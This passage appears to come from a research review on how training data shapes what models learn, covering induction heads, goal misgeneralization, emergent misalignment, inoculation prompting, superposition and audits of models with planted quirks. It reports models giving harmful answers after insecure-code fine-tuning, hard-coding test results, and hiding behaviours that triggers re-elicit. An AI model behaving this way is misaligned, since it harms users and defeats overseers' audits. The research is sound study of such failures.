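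They gave the tokens with the strongest pattern a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, while tokens without it kept a weight of 1. They trained four models at each setting:

| Weight of repeated-phrase tokens | Effect on induction heads |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier and scored higher |
| 4 | Formed earlier and scored higher, often three heads |

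Unlike in the Pythia experiments, suppression here affected whether the heads formed at all, probably because a weight of 0 removed nearly all the reward for copying throughout training. That would put the data below a boundary like the one Aoyama and colleagues found, whereas excluding 10% of the samples for a limited period would not.

This experiment is only a weak test of the equation, because anyone who knows what an induction head does could guess that repeated phrases encourage it. The choice between two rules for parentheses is a harder test, since it isn't obvious which examples would favour either rule.

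### Steering models between two rules for parentheses

In the parentheses task that Li and colleagues designed, a model accepts or rejects a string of up to 40 parentheses. The *counting rule* requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the *nesting rule* also requires correct nesting. The training data contain only strings on which the rules agree:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data |
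| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Yes |
|)) | Reject | Reject | Yes |
|)( | Accept | Reject | No |

The out-of-distribution test uses strings of the third kind. A model that follows the nesting rule scores 1 on this test, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the theory predicts that training will favour the simpler one, which has the lower local learning coefficient. To steer training towards one rule, a researcher therefore has to make the other more complex. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the models that Li and colleagues had trained, then compared the three models closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the counting rule. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change to the data is to give more weight to strings with a large gap between the two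 groups' susceptibilities.

Among the rejected strings with the largest gaps, they recognized two types:

- *Almost nested* strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in (()))). The theory predicted that these would make the nesting rule more complex.
- *Almost equal* strings have two more of one kind of parenthesis than of the other, and closing parentheses run ahead of opening ones for much of the string, as in )))(. The theory predicted that these would make the counting rule more complex.

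Wang and Murfet generated many new strings of each type and used them to replace some of the other rejected strings in the training data. Both rules reject all the new strings, so the altered data still contained no example that showed which rule was correct. They then trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
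| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training data included more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned the counting rule. Including more almost equal strings increased the share of models that learned the nesting rule, but many still did not learn it.

Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to rarity. Of 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, and adding more of a rare type should have a larger effect than adding more of a common one. The almost nested strings did have the larger effect, even though the altered data contained only about half as many of them as almost equal strings.

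Only some of the complexity measurements matched the predictions. As expected, adding almost nested strings raised the local learning coefficient in models that followed the nesting rule and hardly changed it in the others. Adding almost equal strings was expected to raise the coefficient in models that followed the counting rule, but the coefficient fell in all the models, and it fell most in those that followed the nesting rule. These strings had made the intended nesting rule simpler instead of making the counting rule more complex. The relative complexity of the two rules still changed in favor of nesting, so training shifted as planned.

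Wang and Murfet suggest the equation failed here because it applies to very small changes and theirs were large. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training data can change which of two rules a model adopts without revealing the right answer, but weaker evidence for the theory of how this works. The procedure also relied on human judgment. Wang and Murfet described the two types in words, wrote programs to generate them, and passed over some accepted strings with equally large gaps because they could not see what those strings had in common.

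### Cost, scale and side effects

The methods differ in what a researcher needs to know beforehand and in how far anyone has tested them:

| Method | What the researcher needs first | Largest model trained on altered data | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition statistics (Aoyama and colleagues) | A few statistics that determine whether the mechanism forms | 50 million parameters | Not tested |
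| Leaving tokens out of the loss (Şahin and colleagues) | A rule for finding the tokens that the mechanism predicts | 2.8 billion | Much worse prediction of ordinary text |
| Influence scores (Chen and colleagues) | A component and a measure of how well it works | 160 million | None found in two general tests |
| Patterning (Wang and Murfet) | Trained models that already have the mechanism or follow each rule | 3 million (language model) | Higher loss, and changes in other patterns |

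Patterning requires by far the most computation relative to the size of the model. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than that needed for measuring, but they have not tested this. Influence scores took 12 hours on a single A100 processor for the smallest Pythia model and 47 for the 160-million-parameter one. Chen and colleagues also spent 384 hours calculating them for a seven-billion-parameter model, but did not retrain it to test whether the samples they found would affect its heads. Counting repeated pairs takes almost no computation, although finding the boundary required training 60 models.

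Suppressing a useful mechanism makes a model worse at predicting text. After 5,000 steps, the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without repeated pairs had a loss of 3.76 on ordinary text, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. In the patterning experiment, removing repeated phrases also raised the loss and affected how the model responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets. Adding data was safer, as Chen and colleagues found no clear change in general language modelling or factual knowledge after duplicating or adding samples. But in the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour while others gained it. A researcher who tracked a single head could therefore mistake a transfer between heads for a change in the whole mechanism.

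The need to know the rival strategies may be harder to overcome than the resources these methods require. Influence scores can be used without knowing the alternatives, but only to strengthen or weaken a component that someone has already identified. To choose between the parentheses rules, Wang and Murfet needed a description of each rule and models that already followed it.

Li and colleagues found a third rule even in this simple task. Some one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. These models did not use this shortcut on strings like those in training, so their ordinary test scores did not reveal it. A susceptibility table for the two known rules would not include it either.

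Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning for alignment, for example by making it more complex for a model to earn approval with long or flattering answers than with good ones. In the parentheses task, they could tell which models followed the intended rule because the out-of-distribution test separated the rules perfectly. To do the same for alignment, developers would need at least one model that follows the intended strategy and a test reliable enough to identify it.

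## Whether varied data and counterexamples make models more robust

Unlike Wang and Murfet in the parentheses experiment, developers of larger systems rarely know all the strategies a model could adopt. They usually add varied data, or *counterexamples* on which a suspected shortcut fails, and check whether the model behaves better. If it does, the model may have adopted another strategy, or it may still have the old one but use it less often.

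### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong goal.

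Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. They compared these results with how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, which is surprisingly often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinarily trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

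Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over just the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

The agent that ran past the coin contains a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward, which gives some evidence of what the agent learned. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and peaked when the agent touched the end wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. Yet when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chooses actions had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value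 to the wall.

These tests explain why the agents fail, but they don't explain why training with some moved coins helps. Agents trained this way collect more of the moved coins, but they could have learned either to seek coins or to mix seeking coins with running right.

### How rare counterexamples can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few counterexamples may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to bad results in a share α of the training levels (the counterexamples). An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then scores at most α below the best possible average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, training may end with that agent. If 1% of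 levels are counterexamples, the agent could still average 0.99.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it isn't, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels.

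In practice, the result depended on how well the adversary could measure regret. When it was given the best possible reward and could also edit levels, the agents learned the intended goal at every share tested, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also needs a correct reward signal in the rare levels. Without counterexamples, it works only if the edits can create some.

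The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. They then trained 96 of them on a second object, and tested which object every agent chose from each of 276 pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second object lacked. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second object's new feature less. This evidence is behavioural, but it suggests that later data may not erase a goal learned early.

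### Street maps from shortest routes and random walks

Navigation experiments show more clearly what varied data do inside a model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west, but no map. One dataset contained shortest routes, a second contained "noisy" routes, which were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

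Nearly every turn predicted by all three models was legal, so Vafa and colleagues used two stricter tests. *Compression* checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. *Distinction* checks whether it recognizes continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both.

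| Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 120 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model also handled detours better. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 10% of turns, 6% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid, compared with more than 90% of the random-walk model's. When they replaced 75% of turns, the random-walk model's share of valid journeys fell to about half. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions, and they concluded that even this model was far from having recovered the real map.

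Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same kinds of model and reached a different conclusion. They found the activation pattern for each intersection and tested whether the model used it. In one test, they edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, then checked whether the model's next turn was right for the new position.

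| Measurement | Shortest | Noisy | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections identified from activations with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which the position edit usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersections predicted correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering the model in a chosen direction | 26° | 23° | 18° |

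All three models represented the direction of the destination, but only the random-walk model had an accurate map. Its errors came from losing track of its position on that map. The patterns for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the model can act as if it were somewhere else. This happened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A model can therefore behave badly on unfamiliar inputs even when it has the right representation.

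The random-walk model had 39 times as much data as the shortest-route model and many more parameters, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of variety. Two results suggest that data quantity and model size don't fully explain the random-walk model's better map. The noisy-route model had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model and was as large as the random-walk model, yet its map was about as poor as the shortest-route model's. A much narrower model trained on random walks also had a nearly complete map.

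In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the number of examples the same across training tasks. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on a million small grids, with new place names in each grid. One model learned to continue random walks. Another was given a walk that visited every place once and learned to give the shortest route between two places.

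To test for a map, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations for the direction words (such as "NORTH") at different layers. From layer 8 onwards, erasing them no longer affected the random-walk model's ability to complete loops, so by then it had stored its position separately. The shortest-route model depended on the direction words to some extent in every layer.

Fine-tuning the shortest-route model on random walks of 10 to 50 steps raised its accuracy on straight routes across a larger grid from 3.6% to 78%, but it still depended on the direction words throughout. The varied data made the model more robust without replacing its strategy. It remains unclear whether the model would have formed a map if it had seen the same data from the start. The random-walk model also had a different task, predicting the next step instead of planning a route, so the routes alone may not explain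 its map.

### How insecure code changes unrelated answers

Developers of language models often worry more about narrow data changing broad behaviour than about too little variety. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

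Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational. The models still learned to write insecure code in the educational case, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. Plausibly, the original data fit two strategies, "write flawed code" and "harm the user", and the educational purpose removed the support for the second.

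Fine-tuning data can cause emergent misalignment without containing anything harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the model still detects bad intent in the odd answers, but they tested this hypothesis about its internals only through its behaviour.

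### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues turned the educational control into a general method called *inoculation prompting*. They change the training prompts to include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, but leave the answers unchanged. They remove the instruction at test time.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead told the model to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with ordinary lower-case text.

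The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tasks and on unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The wording had to describe the problem. A prompt that said the model writes code, without mentioning errors, did not help.

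Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. To test this, they first taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A matching test with "Alice", who answers in capitals, gave a weaker result.

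Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data had the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Telling it the same about food or shoe size worked much less well.

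They also fine-tuned a model on programming answers that all passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Developers have to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, as they do with counterexamples.
- Small changes in wording can matter. In a task about agreeing with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond".
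- In preliminary tests on two of the four tasks, the protection seemed to weaken with more training.
- Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

### What remains after inoculation

If inoculation prevented a model from learning the unwanted behaviour, no harmless prompt should bring it back. But Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could make models inoculated against insecure code broadly misaligned again. (A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's message.)

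In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. All three reduced misalignment in standard tests, but it could return when the prompt resembled the training context. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that these remedies mainly reduce the general tendencies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the exact trigger produced misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. Including the model's reasoning in the training data cut this to 3.1%.

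*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context in which a model may misbehave, but the misbehaviour also appeared outside that context. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, every related cue the researchers tried raised the rate of misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too.

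*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides the main evidence from model internals. Prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those the inoculation prompt produces, before the model starts to answer. This correlation doesn't identify a circuit, but together with the behavioural results, it suggests that inoculation mostly changes when a model expresses the behaviour, not whether it can.

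Inoculation may still be valuable. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which had begun using the method to train its Claude models. But a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts will overestimate how much misalignment the method has removed.

### Whether circuits can forecast robustness

A model's circuits might be a better guide to its robustness than its behaviour on familiar inputs. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested this on image classifiers. They reasoned that a robust classifier should use much the same circuit to recognize a dog in a photograph and in a painting, and that this circuit should not be the one it uses for horses.

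They extract a circuit for each class in each style of image and measure how similar the circuits are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *circuit alignment score* is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose that a model has these similarities:

| | Dog circuit, paintings | Horse circuit, paintings |
| --- | --- | --- |
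| Dog circuit, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse circuit, photographs | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It would fall if the dog circuit changed between styles, or if the dog and horse circuits became more alike.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay). Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. The rank correlation between the circuit score and accuracy on the unseen style was 0.88, and on two larger datasets it was 0.82 and 0.79.

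Accuracy on held-out images from the training styles takes much less work to measure, and its correlation on PACS was 0.73. Comparing activations directly gave a correlation of 0.58 at best. An existing circuit method that uses unlabelled images of the new style did better than the circuit score on PACS, with a correlation of 0.98, but slightly worse on the other two datasets.

The score needs several kinds of training image. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking of models by circuit score becomes stable as the number of styles grows, but their proof assumes that a higher score goes with higher accuracy, which they support only with experiments. A good forecast also doesn't show that the circuits cause the robustness. In Li and colleagues' question task, certain attention heads helped predict which rule a model followed,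 but removing them hardly changed its answers.

The 48 classifiers differed in architecture and training method, but not in how varied their training data was. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the score could be used to tell if varied data gave a model a new strategy or only taught it to hide the old one.

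## Whether training data can make a model easier to inspect

When outputs don't reveal a model's strategy, researchers have to look inside the model, and it would help if developers could choose training data that made this easier. But "easier to inspect" can mean several things:

- *Separate features.* Each concept has its own direction in the activations, so a researcher can read or change it without disturbing the others.
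- *A short description.* A researcher can state in a few steps what a circuit does, and interventions confirm it.
- *A successful audit.* Someone who doesn't know about a hidden behaviour can find it with an inspection tool.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Patching confirmed a short description of Todd and colleagues' copying head, but the embeddings of the letters it copies contain no information about the letters' values. Even an orderly pattern, such as the Fourier spikes in number embeddings, may not separate anything.

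### Why rare features share directions

Models may represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column of W for each feature is that feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss adds up the squared errors over all examples and features, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

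L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with some probability, called its *sparsity*, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. How the network represented five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

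The simplest case has two equally important features and only one dimension. Suppose that a feature has the value 1 when it occurs. The network can give the first feature the whole dimension and always guess the average for the second. It can also store the features as +1 and −1. ReLU then removes the negative signal, so the network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but the two cancel out when they occur together. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) for the first solution and 2p² for the second:

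| How often each feature occurs | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with opposite directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing the dimension is better when the features occur less than a third of the time. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in trained networks.

A developer could therefore encourage a model to give features separate directions by making those features more common, but only for a few, because most of the people and topics in a large text collection are bound to be rare. Overlap can also have causes other than rarity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Lecomte and colleagues argue that single neurons can come to respond to several unrelated features even when the network has room to keep them apart.

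### Features that occur together

Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave a network only ten dimensions to represent two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were always active together. The network placed the features within each set at right angles to one another, so only features from different sets overlapped. With less room, networks put features that occur together side by side, and with even less, they merged those features into one.

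Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that with real text, overlap between related features can be useful. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained similar networks to compress these lists. If "December" is in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to be there too, so some overlap between their directions helps the network recover "Christmas". Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle.

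The clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues trained the larger network with weight decay, which penalizes large squared weights. Storing d features separately requires squared weights that add up to about d, while a solution that uses only the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence needs about m. Weight decay helped the addition models replace memorized answers with a readable circuit, but here it discourages the network from giving each feature a separate direction.

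Overlapping directions can still be easy to read. A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), although no two of their directions were at right angles. But a researcher who tested the word "Beatles" alone would wrongly conclude that the network had not stored it. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input, but the surrounding words improved recovery in 81% of the passages that contained it.

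### Independent parts of the data

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a property of data that does lead to separation. Suppose two hidden switches influence the text, and given the text so far, the first is on with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. A *joint* representation tracks the probabilities of all four combinations (0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18), which takes three numbers because the four add up to one. A *factored* representation tracks only 0.7 and 0.4, and the four probabilities are calculated by multiplication. For ten switches, the joint representation needs 1,023 numbers and the factored one needs ten. The factored representation loses nothing if the switches are independent given the text, but otherwise it leaves out how they are related.

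Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the combination of all five was encoded as one of 432 tokens, with no indication that the token had parts. A joint representation of the processes would need 242 dimensions, while a factored one, which represents each process separately, would need ten in total. In a four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own nearly orthogonal two-dimensional subspace. Models with a 480-dimensional residual stream also factored the data, even though they had enough room for the joint representation.

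Transformers started with factored representations even when factoring made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so beliefs about the five processes were no longer independent. The models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near that size with 20% noise, but with more noise they later expanded, which improved the models' predictions.

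This suggests that developers could keep two concepts apart by making them vary independently in the data, though nobody has shown this for concepts in a large language model. Not every concept would get its own direction. Directions within each subspace still overlapped, because the model gave similar activations to similar predictions. Shai and colleagues also found the subspaces by varying one hidden process while holding the other four fixed, which they could do only because they had built the data. Someone who hadn't built the data would need another way to find the subspaces, which even then would show what the model tracks but not how its circuits compute it.

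### When a few numbers explain the answers

A short description needs a causal test. Prieto and colleagues ran one on two small models, one that did modular addition and one that gave the direction of one American city from another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once in the data, so co-occurrence could not shape the embeddings. The tasks themselves required the sine and cosine of a number's angle on a circle for addition, and a city's coordinates for directions.

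Prieto and colleagues located these quantities in the embeddings. In one test they removed everything else, which was over 90% of the dimensions, and in another they removed only the quantities.

| What the embeddings kept | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates or angles | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those | 22.4% | 3.1% |

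The short description "the embeddings are a map" therefore covers nearly everything the city model uses. Training data can make such a description possible by setting a task that can be solved with a few quantities. For most behaviour that developers worry about, such as flattery, no one has found quantities equivalent to map coordinates.

### Finding a planted behaviour

To test audits, researchers use *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice.

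Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. They then translated this difference into words, or added it to the model's activations as it generated text. Both methods produced material that resembled the fine-tuning data. An agent based on GPT-5 that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

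Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same topic, so a constant push towards that topic lowered the loss. When they removed the push from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, the agent mostly failed. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces.

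### Sixty-one models with three quirks

If narrow training data make planted behaviours unusually easy to find, finding them is weak evidence that the same methods would find behaviours that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrow data have this effect by planting the same behaviours in different ways. Their 61 models, each with about one billion parameters, came from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each had one of three quirks: believing eight false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

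Six of the seven training methods added the quirk to a finished chat model. They used three kinds of data, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data: example conversations, synthetic documents that described the quirk indirectly, and pairs of better and worse answers. The seventh method, *integrated* training, included the quirk in the model's original training on answer pairs, where it affected less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs.

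A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the OLMo models, the cake quirk appeared on roughly 23% to 31% of relevant prompts, the Italian food quirk on 9% to 15%, and the submarine quirk on 75% to 81%. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary outputs.

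They then tried four tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- *Steering* adds the difference from the original model to the activations and examines the resulting text.
- The *logit lens* converts activations directly into probabilities for tokens.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same but corrects for how activations change between layers.

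For the first two, a language model had to guess the quirk. The test for the lenses was easier, because the judge already knew the quirk and counted the relevant tokens.

The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with every quirk, though the logit lens worked fairly well on the integrated Italian-food model. When Szablewski and colleagues trained submarine models on newly generated examples instead of rewritten existing ones, a quirk of the same strength was generally harder to find. The order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to find anyway. The ranking of the methods often changed between OLMo and Gemma.

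Distillation had the largest effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 "student" models on answers written by models that already had a quirk, always from the other family. These are the shares of correct identifications with activation oracles:

| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
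| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on answer pairs afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

One possible reason is that the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data left its own trace in the model. In a student's training data, the quirk appears only in the teacher's normal writing style.

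The Gemma models were also used to test whether separate features lead to successful audits. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, features relevant to it stood out from the noise in only one of 12 models. On prompts about military topics, relevant features stood out in all five submarine models when compared with the original model, but an auditor would have to know which topic to ask about. This was one autoencoder on one layer of a small model, so a better autoencoder might do more.

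### Is readability an artefact of narrow data?

Narrow data can leave traces that broad training does not. The low scores for integrated training support this, since the quirk was a small part of a varied dataset. But dilution alone does not explain the results. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

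Minder and colleagues had found a much more consistent decline. But mixing also made their models learn the false facts less well, most of all Llama 3.2 1B, and a weaker behaviour may be harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues removed this difference by matching the strength of the behaviour. They also used different tools and quirks, and their unrelated data contained many duplicates, so the disagreement may have more than one cause.

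Training on narrow data is not a practical way to make a model easy to audit. A developer can make a planted behaviour readable by concentrating its examples, but only if they already know what the behaviour is. Auditing tools also worked better with an earlier version of the model to compare against, and there may be no suitable earlier version for a behaviour that formed gradually during pretraining.

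### Inspecting the data instead

Developers may have more success looking for an unwanted behaviour in the data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with Dolci, a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They ran a sparse autoencoder on both kinds of answer, grouped related features, and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers. They predicted that training on the dataset would strengthen those groups.

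After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Dolci, the predictions closely matched the changes in the model's answers (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method revealed that Dolci rewarded some answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. The method also found examples that rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics.

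Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop models learning such behaviours. They removed examples or tokens, steered activations during training, used inoculation prompts, or changed the reward directly:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s is how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an answer full of bold text has r = 3 and s = 2, and a plain answer has r = 2.5 and s = 0. With λ = 0.5, the rewards become 2 and 2.5, so training now favours the plain answer.

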